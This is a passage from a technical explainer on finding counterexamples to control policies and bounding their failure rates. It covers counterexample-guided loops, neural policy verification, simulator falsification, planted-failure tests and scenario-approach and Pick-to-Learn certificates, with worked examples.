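The developer can also give the solver the true requirement, |θ| ≥ 1, instead of a tangent. Many solvers handle the resulting curves and either–or choices by *branch and bound*. They divide the possible policies into regions and calculate how good a policy in each region could be at best. They discard a region if this best case is worse than a policy they have already found. The *optimality gap* is the difference between the best policy found and the best that could still exist.

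Gimelfarb and colleagues build on such a solver in a method called Constraint-Generation Policy Optimization. A scenario in their method consists of a starting state, a sequence of random disturbances such as rainfall, and a plan of actions for comparison. The policy's error on that scenario is the plan's reward minus the policy's own reward. The method alternates between two problems:

1. The outer problem finds the parameters with the lowest worst-case error on the scenarios collected so far.
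2. The inner problem searches all allowed starting states, disturbances and plans for the scenario on which this policy has the largest error, and adds it to the collection.

The loop stops when the new scenario no longer changes the solution of the outer problem.

In the worked example, a particle starts anywhere between 0 and 5 and must reach 10 in a single move. The policy moves it by b + ws, where s is the starting position. The first collected scenario starts at 0, and solving the outer problem gives b = 10 and w = 0, so the particle always moves by 10. Solving the inner problem then shows that a particle starting at 5 overshoots to 15. With this scenario added, the outer problem gives b = 10 and w = −1. The particle now moves by 10 − s and reaches the target from every starting position. Two scenarios were enough because solving the inner problem covered the infinitely many other starting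 positions by calculation.

If the loop stops and rewards change continuously with the parameters and the actions, the policy is optimal among those of the chosen form. The loop may never stop unless the rewards also satisfy convexity conditions, but each round still gives a policy and a bound on its worst-case error. The continuity condition excludes some useful policies. For example, if a policy orders more stock whenever the level falls below a threshold, a slight change in the threshold can make the order, and therefore the reward, jump. Even for such a policy, an inner result of zero means that no plan does better on any allowed scenario.

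The guarantee is weaker when disturbances are random. The inner problem covers only a range that contains each disturbance with probability at least p, so over T steps the error bound is guaranteed only with probability pᵀ. Gimelfarb and colleagues set p to 99.5%, which gives about 95% over ten steps. The same p would give about 61% over 100 steps.

They tested the method on four tasks. The first was ordering stock over eight periods, where policies that ordered less as the stock rose had the lowest error, and fixed orders did relatively poorly. The second was managing two connected reservoirs over ten periods, where the method found near-optimal rules that release one fixed amount above a threshold and another below it. The inner problem also showed that the best constant release would run both reservoirs dry in a drought, because it has to release enough water to prevent overflow in heavy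 rain, and the test penalised overflow ten times as heavily as shortage. The other tasks were balancing two masses on a pole for six steps and deciding when to fire at an incoming missile, and the final policies for both had a worst-case error of zero.

Even these small problems produced large calculations. For one type of reservoir policy, the last outer problem had 1,200 yes–no variables and 7,133 continuous ones, and the outer problem grows with every round. Gimelfarb and colleagues limited each run to two hours and let the solver stop at an optimality gap of 5%. The worst scenario the solver found might therefore not be quite the worst that exists, so a certificate should give the solver's upper bound on the error rather than the error in that scenario. They describe the computing needed for larger problems as a challenge. The method also requires equations for the policy and its surroundings.

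Solvers of this type can also optimize one policy shared by several decision processes. They can find the exact optimum for small cases, but Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) report that the standard formulation is hard to solve for larger ones.

### Choosing at random between policies

If a coin toss before each run sets θ to −1 or +1, the car in the steering example passes every time. Averaging the two values would give θ = 0, and the car would crash every time. As before, the average outcome is linear in the probabilities, however complicated the effect of θ is.

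The robot also benefits from tossing one coin before it leaves and following either left–left or right–right for the whole trip. This gives it a 50% chance of success whether the day is dry or icy. If it tosses a separate coin at each junction, its chance is only 25% on either kind of day, and no other choice of x and y raises the lower of the two chances above 25%. Rickard and colleagues note that, within a single Markov decision process, randomising at each state can always match a random choice between whole policies. With several processes, it may not, as the robot example shows.

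The choice of probabilities can be treated as a game between the developer and an opponent. The developer assigns a probability to each fixed policy, and the opponent picks a scenario to minimize the chance of success. When neither can improve by changing strategy, the developer has the best worst-case average, and the scenarios the opponent uses are the support scenarios.

Solving the game requires a table of every fixed policy's result on every scenario. Ten states and four actions give about a million policies, so with the 200 scenarios that Rickard and colleagues sampled, the table would have about 210 million entries. This method solved their toy model in 0.75 seconds but timed out on all the others. They also tried randomising at each state and improving the policy step by step on whichever scenario was currently worst. That avoids the table, but the problem is no longer linear, and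 they have not yet proved that the method converges. The drone tests took between 16 and 26 hours with this second method.

Individual runs can still fail. In the motor example, suppose the developer accepts a 1% chance of failure on each scenario. The motor can then pick a whole-number speed from 0 to 99, each with probability 1%. No scenario fails more than 1% of the time, but every speed the motor might pick fails one of the first 100 scenarios. The average speed is 49.5, even if the suite has 100,000 scenarios and no speed below 100,000 passes them all.

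## What has been shown when a search for counterexamples stops finding any?

The cutting-plane loop alternates between choosing a policy and searching for a scenario on which it fails. The same loop can work with nonlinear margins or none, as long as the developer can find a policy that passes every scenario collected so far. A *learner* proposes a policy, and a *checker* looks for a counterexample. If the checker finds one, the learner's next policy must pass it and all earlier counterexamples. The loop stops when the checker finds none.

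Suppose a traffic light turns yellow while a car is approaching at 14 metres per second. The car needs 20 metres to stop, and the light stays yellow for three seconds, long enough for the car to travel 42 metres. The policy is to stop if the light is at least θ metres away and otherwise to drive on. The suite has 100 scenarios, in which the car is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 metres from the light when it turns yellow.

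| Round | Proposed θ | Counterexample | What happens | θ must now be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 metres | The car brakes but can't stop in time | 11 or more |
| 2 | 80 | 60 metres | The car drives on and meets a red light | 11 to 60 |
| 3 | 35 | None | | |

If the learner had to pass only the latest counterexample, it could go back to θ = 1 after the second round.

If the checker runs all 100 distances in round 3 and finds no failure, that proves the policy passes the whole suite. But suppose the learner proposes θ = 18, which also fits both counterexamples, and the checker runs only ten random distances. This policy fails at 18 and 19 metres, where the car brakes with too little room. There is an 81% chance that the checker misses both distances, in which case the loop ends with this faulty policy.

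### Program sketching

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) used this kind of loop to complete unfinished computer programs. The programmer writes a simple reference program that defines the right answers and a sketch, which is a program with holes in place of the hard parts. In one example, the task is to find the rightmost 0 in a binary word. The sketch is a short formula with two missing constants, and the method fills them in as 0 and 1.

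Writing c for the contents of the holes, x for an input, S for the sketch and P for the reference program, the goal is to find a c such that

S(x, c) = P(x) for every x

The learner and the checker are both SAT solvers, programs that either find values that make a logical formula true or prove that none exist. The learner looks for a c that gives the right answer on all inputs collected so far. The checker looks for an input on which the completed sketch gives a wrong answer. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) calls this method *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS.

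Either solver can end the loop with a proof. If the checker finds no input on which the program fails, the program is correct on every input. If the learner finds no c that works on all the inputs collected so far, no way of filling the holes works on every input.

The number of rounds can't exceed the number of possible inputs, and in practice it was far smaller. The loop took 59 rounds on a sketch that reverses the order of 64 bits, which has about 18 quintillion possible inputs and 522 unknown bits in its holes. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of rounds rose roughly in line with the number of unknown bits. This is plausible, since 522 bits would take 522 rounds if each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Input size also had some effect. Four sketches with the same 45 unknown bits took between 4 and 24 rounds as the input grew from 4 bits to 32.

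The proof covers only inputs of the stated size. For example, one sketch completes a fast method for multiplying large numbers. The resulting code reportedly works for numbers of any length, but the solver proved it only for a small fixed length.

### A complete checker for neural networks

A policy that acts many times in a row is harder to check than a formula, because each action changes the state in which it takes the next one. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, check neural networks that choose between a limited number of actions, such as which block to move. In their method, *policy predicate abstraction*, a predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the state, such as "x is at most 5". States with the same answers to all the predicates form a group. The checker then repeats three steps:

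1. Draw an arrow from one group to another if the policy can move the system from some state in the first to some state in the second.
2. Look for a path of arrows from a starting state's group to a group that contains an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe, because every real run follows the arrows.
3. If there is a path, try to find a real run that follows it. If the run exists, the policy is unsafe. If the attempt fails, add predicates that split a group on the path, and return to step 1.

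A path that no real run follows is called *spurious*. For example, suppose a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor, and cell 10 is a staircase. The policy moves the robot one cell to the right each time, except in cell 5, where it waits forever. If cells 0 to 9 form one group, an arrow leads from that group to the staircase, because the policy would move a robot from cell 9 to cell 10. The path along that arrow is spurious, since the robot never gets past cell 5.

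Splitting off cell 9 leaves an arrow from cell 8 to cell 9, so the checker has to split off cells 8, 7 and 6 as well. Cells 0 to 5 then form their own group, and no arrow leaves it, so the policy is safe. Splitting on the predicate "x is at most 5" would have proved this in one split. Both proofs depend on where the robot starts, because a robot placed in cell 6 would fall down the stairs.

A good choice of predicates can therefore save many rounds. When a path is spurious because the network does not pick the action the path needs, the checker finds another state in the same group where the network does, and adds predicates that separate the two states. In the corridor, this could separate cell 5 from cell 6. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried using only the variables that affect the network's decision.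 This sometimes made the proof faster, but no version of the method was best throughout.

The 2023 experiments by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann covered 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The tasks were stacking four to eight blocks, solving a sliding puzzle with eight tiles and driving a truck across a bridge with limited capacity. In the block tasks, a state was unsafe if too many blocks were on the table. With a limit of 12 hours per network, the checker proved 14 networks safe, found six unsafe and left seven undecided. Larger networks took much longer. In one four-block task, the proof took about six minutes with 16 neurons per layer, ten minutes with 32 and seven hours with 64.

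A proof of safety doesn't show that a policy is useful. Two of the 14 safe networks were for the sliding puzzle. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues report in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* that the networks for this puzzle never reach the goal.

Jain and colleagues trained collections of decision trees to imitate neural networks, because trees are easier to check. Some proofs for the trees took seconds, although the checker had run out of time on the original network after 12 hours. But the proofs apply only to the trees, which can behave differently from the network. In a robot navigation task, the network drove into walls, while the trees trained to imitate it were safe because they turned away at the last step.

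The proof also applies only to the checker's model of the world. The navigation robot's sensor readings follow equations that the checker can't handle, so Jain and colleagues let the readings vary over ranges meant to include all the real ones. If the ranges include them, a proof of safety also holds for the real equations, but a crash found in the model may not be possible under those equations, because it could depend on readings that never occur.

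### Worst-case searches that can miss the worst case

For larger problems, the checker may have to use an approximate worst-case search. Some approximate searches, such as those run by the branch-and-bound solvers described earlier, can limit how far the true lowest margin is below the lowest one found. Suppose the search finds a lowest margin of 0.3 and guarantees that the true one is no more than 0.1 below that. Every scenario then passes with a margin of at least 0.2. If the search finds 0.05 instead, the policy could still fail a scenario by up to 0.05. The developer can rule this out by continuing the loop until the lowest margin found is at least 0.1, although the resulting policy may cost more.

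Other searches have no known gap. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, study a version of the cutting-plane loop for margins that are concave in θ but may depend on the scenario in any way. They prove that, with an exact search, the loop converges to the optimal policy among those that pass every scenario. If the search is only approximate, they say, the developer can't be sure that a given policy passes them all.

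One of their approximate searches uses the slope of the margin at a typical scenario to choose which extreme scenario to try. Suppose the wind strength u ranges from −1 to 1 and the policy's margin is 0.3 + 0.2u − 0.8u³. At u = 0 the margin rises with u, so the search tries u = −1, where the margin is 0.9, and misses the margin of −0.3 at u = 1.

Such mistakes affect only the claim that the final policy passes. Every counterexample the search finds is a real failure, so the requirements it adds are correct. Any policy that passes the whole suite therefore has at least the cost of the lowest-cost policy that passes the collected scenarios. If no policy passes the collected scenarios, none passes the whole suite.

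If the developer also has a safe but expensive backup policy, the same results can give an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest policy that passes every scenario. Suppose the current policy costs 6 and fails its worst scenario by 0.2, while the backup costs 10 and passes every scenario by at least 0.8. The developer can average the two policies' parameters, with 20% of the weight on the backup. Because the margins are concave, the averaged policy's margin on any scenario is at least 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so it passes them all. If cost is linear in the parameters, the averaged policy costs 6.8, so the cheapest policy that passes every scenario costs between 6 and 6.8.

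This calculation needs a reliable upper limit on the worst failure. If an approximate search found a failure of only 0.1, the developer would give the backup a weight of 11%, and the average policy could still fail by 0.09.

Mutapcic and Boyd report that the loop usually found a good approximate solution in about ten rounds. For one example they knew of no exact search, so they carefully checked the final solution for failures the loop might have missed.

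### Searching in a simulator

Many driving tests use *heuristic* checkers, which look for failures in a simulator without a guarantee of finding them. Some choose scenarios at random. Others use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate model to past results and runs the scenarios where the predicted margin is low or uncertain. Still others train an adversary, such as a second car, to cause a crash.

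Scenic is a programming language for describing a range of scenarios, and VerifAI is a toolkit that searches them. A Scenic program might place a slow car somewhere between 10 and 40 metres ahead of the car under test. *Falsification of Driving Systems*, the documentation for ScenicRules, a driving-test system built on both tools, describes a loop in which a sampler picks values for the settings left open, such as that distance, the simulator runs the scenario, and a monitor scores the result against the driving rules.

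The score is usually a margin. Seshia, one of VerifAI's developers, gives the example of a rule that a vehicle must stay more than a distance δ from an obstacle. The score is then the smallest value of the vehicle's distance from the obstacle minus δ during the run.

An *active* sampler uses these scores to choose the next scenario, while a *passive* one ignores them. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* explains that active samplers therefore need a monitor. ScenicRules offers two passive samplers, one random and one that spreads its choices evenly over the space. Its two active samplers are a cross-entropy sampler, which makes settings that led to low scores more likely, and a bandit sampler, which divides its runs between settings that led to low scores and settings it has rarely tried.

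The example configuration in the documentation makes 30 runs. If the random sampler makes 30 independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the policy fails on less than 10% of the scenarios that the Scenic program generates. This bound doesn't apply to 30 runs without a failure by an active sampler, because those runs aren't a random sample.

These tools are useful for finding and fixing failures. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used them on an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to help steer a taxiing aircraft along a runway. They searched in a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail, looked for the causes and retrained the network.

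### A trained adversary

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared a trained adversary with cross-entropy sampling for testing an adaptive cruise control that can also change lanes. The adversary drives in front of the cars under test and succeeds if it makes them crash into each other while staying safe itself. A reinforcement-learning program controls its steering and acceleration using laser distance readings, whereas the cross-entropy sampler can only adjust the settings of a driving pattern that a person has written.

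Each search used 1,000 runs, and Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment four times. The table gives the averages, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Road | Search | Failures found in 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Failures found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single lane | Trained adversary | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
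| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Trained adversary | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the trained adversary needs fewer runs per failure on the road with several lanes. But its runs take more than three times as long there, so cross-entropy sampling still finds more failures per hour. Risk scores, which are based on speed, braking and how close the cars were, were higher for the adversary's crashes on that road and for the cross-entropy crashes on the single-lane road.

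The study shows that the cruise control can fail when another driver is hostile. Nobody knows how many kinds of failure the system has, so the study doesn't show how likely either search is to miss one.

### Planted failures

A tester can measure how often a search misses failures by running it on policies with known failures. For example, a colleague could alter 50 copies of a driving policy so that each fails in some situation, without telling the tester which situation. If the search finds the failure in 40 copies, its estimated detection rate is 80%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 68% for failures of the kind the colleague planted.

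Real failures may be harder to find than planted ones. If a colleague makes the car ignore all red lights, almost any search will find the failure, but a real policy might ignore a red light only at dusk behind a lorry. The test is more informative if it includes failures of different sizes and reports a detection rate for each, though it still gives no rate for kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. The rate may also change with the setting, since Chang and colleagues' adversary found far fewer failures than cross-entropy sampling on one road and more on the other.

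Planted failures are better at showing that a search is bad than that it is good. If a search misses half of the obvious planted failures, its finding no others is weak evidence that none exist. Planted failures can also reveal a faulty grader that marks crashes as passes.

A complete checker can supply known failures without anyone planting them. Vinzent and colleagues also ran six methods from a general-purpose verification tool, nuXmv, on the 27 networks. Two of the methods found all six networks known to be unsafe, one found five, one found one and two found none. Even finding all six shows only that a method's detection rate is at least 61%, with 95% confidence. These failures may also have been easy to find, since the unsafe runs were at most four steps long, and the seven undecided networks could contain harder ones.

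### Is a clean search evidence?

A heuristic search that finds no failures is no evidence of safety if nobody knows how good the search is at finding them. The scenarios tested aren't a random sample, so the policy could fail on any scenario that the search skipped. A search that can't find failures would also come back empty for a policy that has many.

A measured detection rate changes this. Suppose a search finds a failure 80% of the time if the policy has one, and the tester starts with a 50% belief that it does. The search comes back clean with probability 20% if there is a failure and 100% if there isn't. After a clean search, the probability of a failure is

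(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 17%

A tester who started at 90% would end at 64%, and one who started at 10% would end at about 2%. If the detection rate is only 68%, the lower limit from the planted failures, a tester who started at 50% would end at 24% instead of 17%. If that tester thinks the search is equally likely to detect 80% of failures or none, they would end at 37.5%.

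Repeating a search helps only if the second run can find failures that the first missed. If a policy starts with a 50% chance of having a failure, and each search has an independent 80% chance of finding it, one clean search reduces the probability of a failure to about 17% and a second reduces it to about 4%. But if the search always finds four of five equally likely kinds of failure and never finds the fifth, the probability stays at about 17% after the second search. A different type of search is more likely to find what the first one missed.

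The 80% detection rate can also support a certificate, with 80% confidence, that the suite has no failures. In a suite of 100,000 scenarios with a single failure, random testing needs 80,000 runs to reach that confidence. A good search might need only 1,000, but the certificate is then valid only if the detection rate holds for this failure. Srivastava's limit implies that the rate can't hold for failures scattered at random, so the failures must follow some pattern the search can use.

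A clean search is also weaker evidence if the developer has used the same search to improve the policy. Suppose a policy starts with ten separate failures, and each has an 80% chance of being a kind that the search can find. The developer runs the search, fixes what it finds and repeats until it finds nothing. The final search is certain to be clean, but on average two failures remain, and the chance that at least one remains is 89%. The 80% detection rate applied to the original failures but doesn't apply to the remaining ones, because the repairs removed all the failures that the search could find.

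The developer could instead check the repaired policy with a search that played no part in the repairs, after measuring how often that search finds failures planted in the policy. Testing the policy on a new random sample of scenarios also works, whichever search guided the repairs.

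## Can the number of counterexamples used bound the failures not yet seen?

A developer who repairs a policy until it passes every scenario run so far normally needs fresh scenarios to test it. For some design procedures, the *scenario approach* lets the developer certify the policy using the same scenarios that shaped it. Calafiore and Campi introduced the approach in the mid-2000s for designing controllers, and Campi and Garatti developed much of the later theory. The developer draws N scenarios at random, finds the best policy that passes all of them, and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate on new scenarios.

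The main condition in *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) is that the scenarios are drawn independently from a single distribution, which can be unknown. If the developer draws at random from a finite suite, the failure rate is the share of the suite that the policy fails.

### Setting one scenario aside

Suppose the policy has d parameters and the margins are linear or concave in them, so at most d scenarios can be support scenarios. The developer draws N + 1 scenarios, sets one aside at random and designs the policy on the other N. If the policy fails the held-out scenario, including that scenario would have changed the policy, so it is a support scenario of the full set. At most d of the N + 1 are support scenarios, so this happens with probability at most d/(N + 1). With two parameters and 400 design scenarios, the policy fails a new scenario with probability at most 2/401,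 or 0.5%.

That figure is an average over all the draws the developer might have made, and an unlucky draw could give a much worse policy. Campi and Garatti proved a bound with a stated confidence. The failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1−β if

Σ (from i = 0 to d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

This is the same formula as for a fixed policy that is allowed to fail up to d−1 of its N test runs. At 95% confidence, limiting the failure rate to 1% takes 299 scenarios for one parameter, 473 for two and about 1,570 for ten.

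The one-parameter case is easy to check. Suppose each scenario requires a motor to run at some minimum speed, and the developer chooses the highest minimum in the sample. This speed fails more than a share ε of scenarios only if none of the N draws came from the most demanding share ε. The probability of that is (1−ε)ᴺ, as in zero-failure sampling.

The bound is useless for a neural network with a million weights. It would need more than a million scenarios to give any limit below 100%, and it also requires concave margins, which the network would not have.

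### Counting the scenarios that mattered

A later version of the theory replaces d with k, a number the developer observes after designing the policy. It is the size of the smallest group of sampled scenarios that would have produced the same policy on its own. For example, a policy with ten parameters might depend on only three scenarios, in which case k is 3.

This version does not need convexity. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) list what the design procedure has to satisfy instead:

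- The order of the scenarios makes no difference.
- Adding scenarios that the policy already passes leaves the policy unchanged.
- Adding a scenario that the policy fails changes the policy.

Choosing the lowest-cost policy that passes every sampled scenario meets these conditions even when the margins are curved, as long as a fixed rule breaks ties. The limit ε on the failure rate is then the solution of

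(β/N) Σ (from m = k to N−1) [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] (1−ε)ᵐ⁻ᴺ = 1

The equation is equivalent to a simpler condition on N runs of a policy that fails with probability ε. The expected number of failures, multiplied by the probability of exactly k failures, must equal β times the probability of more than k. For N = 400 and k = 2, an ε of 4.83% gives 19.3 expected failures and a probability of 5.2 in ten million for exactly two. The product is 10⁻⁵, so the limit is 4.8% at a confidence of 1−10⁻⁵.

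| Scenarios that determine the policy, out of 400 | Limit on the failure rate at confidence 1−10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 6.4% |
| 16 | 11.4% |
| 50 | 23% |

With two parameters and concave margins, the older formula gives 3.5% instead of 4.8%. The 4.8% figure is higher because k is not known before the draw.

When the margins are not concave, k can be hard to find and can be as large as N, as with the motor that shakes in a different speed band in every scenario. A group larger than the smallest one still gives a valid but weaker limit.

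In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) get a limit with little computation for some non-convex problems. Their method applies when the uncertain quantity only shifts the requirement, as in the power-station problem described earlier. In that problem, at most 24 scenarios, one for each hour, determine which schedules are acceptable. The developer can find those scenarios by scanning the data, without solving the scheduling problem. With 1,000 independent scenarios, 24 of them setting the requirements, the limit is 5.7% at a confidence of 1−10⁻⁵.

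This limit covers every schedule that meets the requirements, including a poor one from a solver that stopped early. It can be too cautious, because a schedule with spare capacity may also meet demand higher than any in the sample. Gallo and colleagues tested the method on Spanish electricity demand and found that the limits were only slightly weaker than those from the general theory.

A large k doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Berger and Jungers give an example in which each scenario forbids one whole number, and the policy is 1 plus the sum of the forbidden numbers in the sample. The policy is larger than any of them, so it passes every scenario in the sample. Removing any non-zero number from the sum would change the policy, so no small group of the scenarios would produce the same one.

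Yet the failure rate is low when the sample is large. The policy can fail more than 1% of new scenarios only if it lands on a number that comes up more than 1% of the time and is missing from the sample. There are fewer than 100 such numbers, and each is missing from 1,000 draws with probability below 0.0044%, so the chance that the policy fails more than 1% of new scenarios is under 0.5%. The procedure breaks the second of the three conditions because adding a scenario that the policy passes changes the sum.

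### Pick-to-Learn

Many training procedures use all the data they receive, so k would be close to N. *Pick-to-Learn*, which Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti introduced in 2023, wraps such a procedure in a loop that gives it as few scenarios as possible. The developer draws a pool of N scenarios and chooses a starting policy without looking at them. The loop then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy on every scenario in the pool that the loop has not yet picked.
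2. If they all pass, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick the scenario with the worst failure and add it to the training set.
4. Train the policy on the training set alone and return to step 1.

The final training set is a *compression set*, because running the same loop on those scenarios alone would give the same policy. Its size is k in the equation above. The training step can use any method, even one that finds only a rough optimum, if the same picks always lead to the same policy, so a method that uses random numbers needs a fixed seed.

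The loop resembles the counterexample-driven loops described earlier, but here the scenarios are drawn at random and the developer counts the ones used. A small count limits the failure rate because the scenarios the loop did not pick work almost like a separate test. If the loop picks two scenarios out of 400, the policy has passed the other 398 without training on them. A policy that fails 5.6% of the time would pass 398 random scenarios with a probability of about one in eight billion.

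The loop used the whole pool to choose the two scenarios, so the other 398 are not quite a fresh test. To allow for this, suppose the developer had trained a policy on each of the 79,800 possible pairs. The chance that any of these policies fails more than 5.6% of the time and still passes its other 398 scenarios is at most 79,800 times one in eight billion, or about 10⁻⁵. The number of picks was also not known in advance. Dividing β equally among the 400 possible numbers, from 0 to 399, accounts for this and raises the limit on the failure rate to 7.0%.

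With 200 picks, there would be about 10¹¹⁹ possible training sets and only 200 scenarios left to test each one. This argument would then give a limit of 76%, even if the number of picks were fixed in advance. If a policy passes only the scenarios it has memorised, the loop picks the entire pool and the limit is 100%.

This style of argument goes back to a 1986 report by Littlestone and Warmuth. The equation gives 4.8% instead of 7.0% because it also uses the fact that deleting scenarios the loop never picked doesn't change its picks. None of those scenarios was ever the worst failure. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) call this the *preference property* in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* and use it to give a short proof of the bound.

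The proof starts with a "bad" set of picks, meaning one that a new scenario would change with probability greater than ε. The loop can end with this set only if every other scenario leaves it unchanged. As the pool grows from m scenarios to N, the chance of ending with that set is therefore multiplied by at most (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ᵐ. For any m, the chances of all bad sets add up to at most 1. Paccagnan and Tirlea take a weighted average of the resulting bounds over all values of m and choose the weights so that the total is β, which gives the equation for ε. The result also bounds the failure rate, because the loop would pick any new scenario that the final policy fails.

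They also prove that no better bound follows from the preference property alone. Their worst case draws N random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and keeps them in order from the smallest until one is not below the threshold for its position. The thresholds are slightly above the limits the equation gives for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever the procedure keeps fewer than N numbers, the probability that a new number changes the selection is just above the limit. As the thresholds approach the limits, the chance of exceeding the limit approaches β, the error the bound allows. Better bounds are possible for procedures with more structure, such as the convex ones.

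The number of parameters does not appear in the equation, so the bound can be useful for neural networks. In *Sample Compression Unleashed*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025) used Pick-to-Learn to train networks, including the language model DistilBERT, to classify images and text. They also studied bounds that hold when the final model still makes mistakes on the unpicked data. For two picks and no mistakes on the other 398, an earlier bound that they build on gives 6.2% at confidence 1−10⁻⁵, and three mistakes raise it to 8.3%.

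If the training step can't fix the last failures, the developer can also count them as picks. Three leftover failures bring k to 5, and the table gives 6.4% for that value.

### The flight with 400 wind records

*Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem* (Campi and Garatti, 2026) gives a worked example. A simulated aircraft flies 20 units in a straight line through uncertain crosswinds. A zone with poor radio connection lies close to its route, and a flight fails if it enters the zone. The pool has 400 scenarios, each consisting of one wind record.

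The controller uses *model predictive control*. At each of 200 steps, it plans the next 20 steps and carries out only the first. The plans don't account for the wind. To keep the aircraft away from the zone, the controller pulls it towards an imaginary line beside the route. The policy has two parameters, the position of the line (ν) and the strength of the pull (ρ). The training step looks for the values that give the shortest average flight while keeping the aircraft out of the zone on every picked wind record.

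| Check | Strength ρ | Position ν | Records checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 400 | Some flights enter the zone, and the loop picks the worst |
| 2 | 14.11 | −4.71 | 399 | One flight enters the zone, and the loop picks it |
| 3 | 7.59 | −4.55 | 398 | No flight enters the zone |

The loop picked two records, so with confidence 1−10⁻⁵, the aircraft enters the zone on at most 4.8% of new flights. At 95% confidence, the limit would be 2.2%.

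Other ways of using 400 records give different limits at the higher confidence.

| Use of the 400 records | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Test a policy fixed beforehand, with no failures | 2.8% |
| Design a policy with two parameters and concave margins | 3.5% |
| Pick-to-Learn with two picks | 4.8% |
| Design on 200, test on the other 200 with no failures | 5.6% |

The first row does not apply to the flight because the records determined the policy. The second does not apply because the margin may not be concave in ρ and ν.

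A separate test set can give a limit as low as Pick-to-Learn's, or lower. If the developer designed the policy on 167 records and it passed the other 233, the limit would also be 4.8%. But one failure among the 233 would raise the limit to 5.9%, and if the developer then repaired the policy, they would need new records to test it again. Pick-to-Learn, by contrast, can use every failure in the pool for training.

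The method saves runs only on scenarios outside the pool. The three checks took 400 + 399 + 398 = 1,197 simulated flights, about three times the size of the pool, and the training step needed additional flights to try out values of ρ and ν. If the 400 records were random draws from a suite of 100,000, the certificate would bound the number of failures in the suite at about 4,800.

Certifying a lower failure rate requires a larger pool of scenarios. With two picks, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence requires about 880 scenarios, compared with 299 for a policy fixed beforehand.

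Campi and Garatti call the flight a toy problem. They generated the winds from a mathematical model, so the records were independent draws from one distribution. Wind records from consecutive days at a real airport might not be independent, because a storm can last for several days.

### Requirements added after the design

Carè and colleagues show that a developer needs no new data to certify a requirement that the policy was not designed to meet. The developer counts the unpicked scenarios on which the finished policy breaks the new requirement, adds that number to k and solves the same equation.

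The proof treats the design procedure as if it returned both the policy and the number of sampled scenarios that break the new requirement. Adding a scenario that breaks this requirement would raise that number and so change the output, just as adding a failure changes the policy in the original theory.

In the flight example, Campi and Garatti moved the edge of the forbidden zone by 0.125 units, and 14 of the 398 unpicked flights entered the larger zone. Adding the two picked flights makes k 16 and the limit 11.4%. A milder requirement forbids only stays of ten or more consecutive moments inside the zone. Only three unpicked flights violated it, so k is 5 and the limit is 6.4%. These limits are well above the observed shares of 3.5% and 0.8%, partly because the confidence level is so high.

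They also bounded flight length. Of the unpicked flights, 105 were longer than 20.05 units, which gives a k of 107 and a limit of 41.2% at confidence 1−10⁻⁷. They did this for 100 lengths. The chance that any of the 100 limits is wrong is at most 100 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵, so they all hold together at the original confidence.

The developer can choose a requirement after the design is finished but can't fit it to the recorded flights. If the developer drew a new forbidden zone through the gaps between the 400 flight paths, none of those flights would violate it, but a new flight might well cross it.

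### Running only the flagged scenarios

Checking the whole pool in every round takes a long time if each run is slow. *Approximate Pick-to-Learn* avoids this by using predictions to decide which scenarios to run. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a simulated race in which one drone tries to overtake another on the way to a gate.

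The loop trains a surrogate to predict whether the racing drone will pass each scenario, while the drone's own policy stays the same. Each scenario is a starting state, given by the positions and velocities of both drones, and the drone passes if it reaches the gate ahead of its rival without breaking any safety rule. The certificate limits how often the surrogate is wrong, which limits the drone's failure rate only indirectly. If the surrogate predicts failure for 20% of states and is wrong on at most 10% of all states, the drone fails from at most 30% of them.

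The algorithm starts with a large pool of states that nobody has run and a smaller *calibration set* of states with known results. It then works as follows:

1. Give every state a score for how likely the surrogate is to be wrong there. The main version gives high scores to states near the predicted boundary between pass and fail.
2. Compare the scores with the surrogate's actual errors on the calibration set, and raise all the scores enough to allow for most of those errors.
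3. If no unpicked state in the pool has a score of 0.3 or more, stop.
4. Otherwise, run the drone from the state with the highest score, retrain the surrogate on all the picked states and return to step 1.

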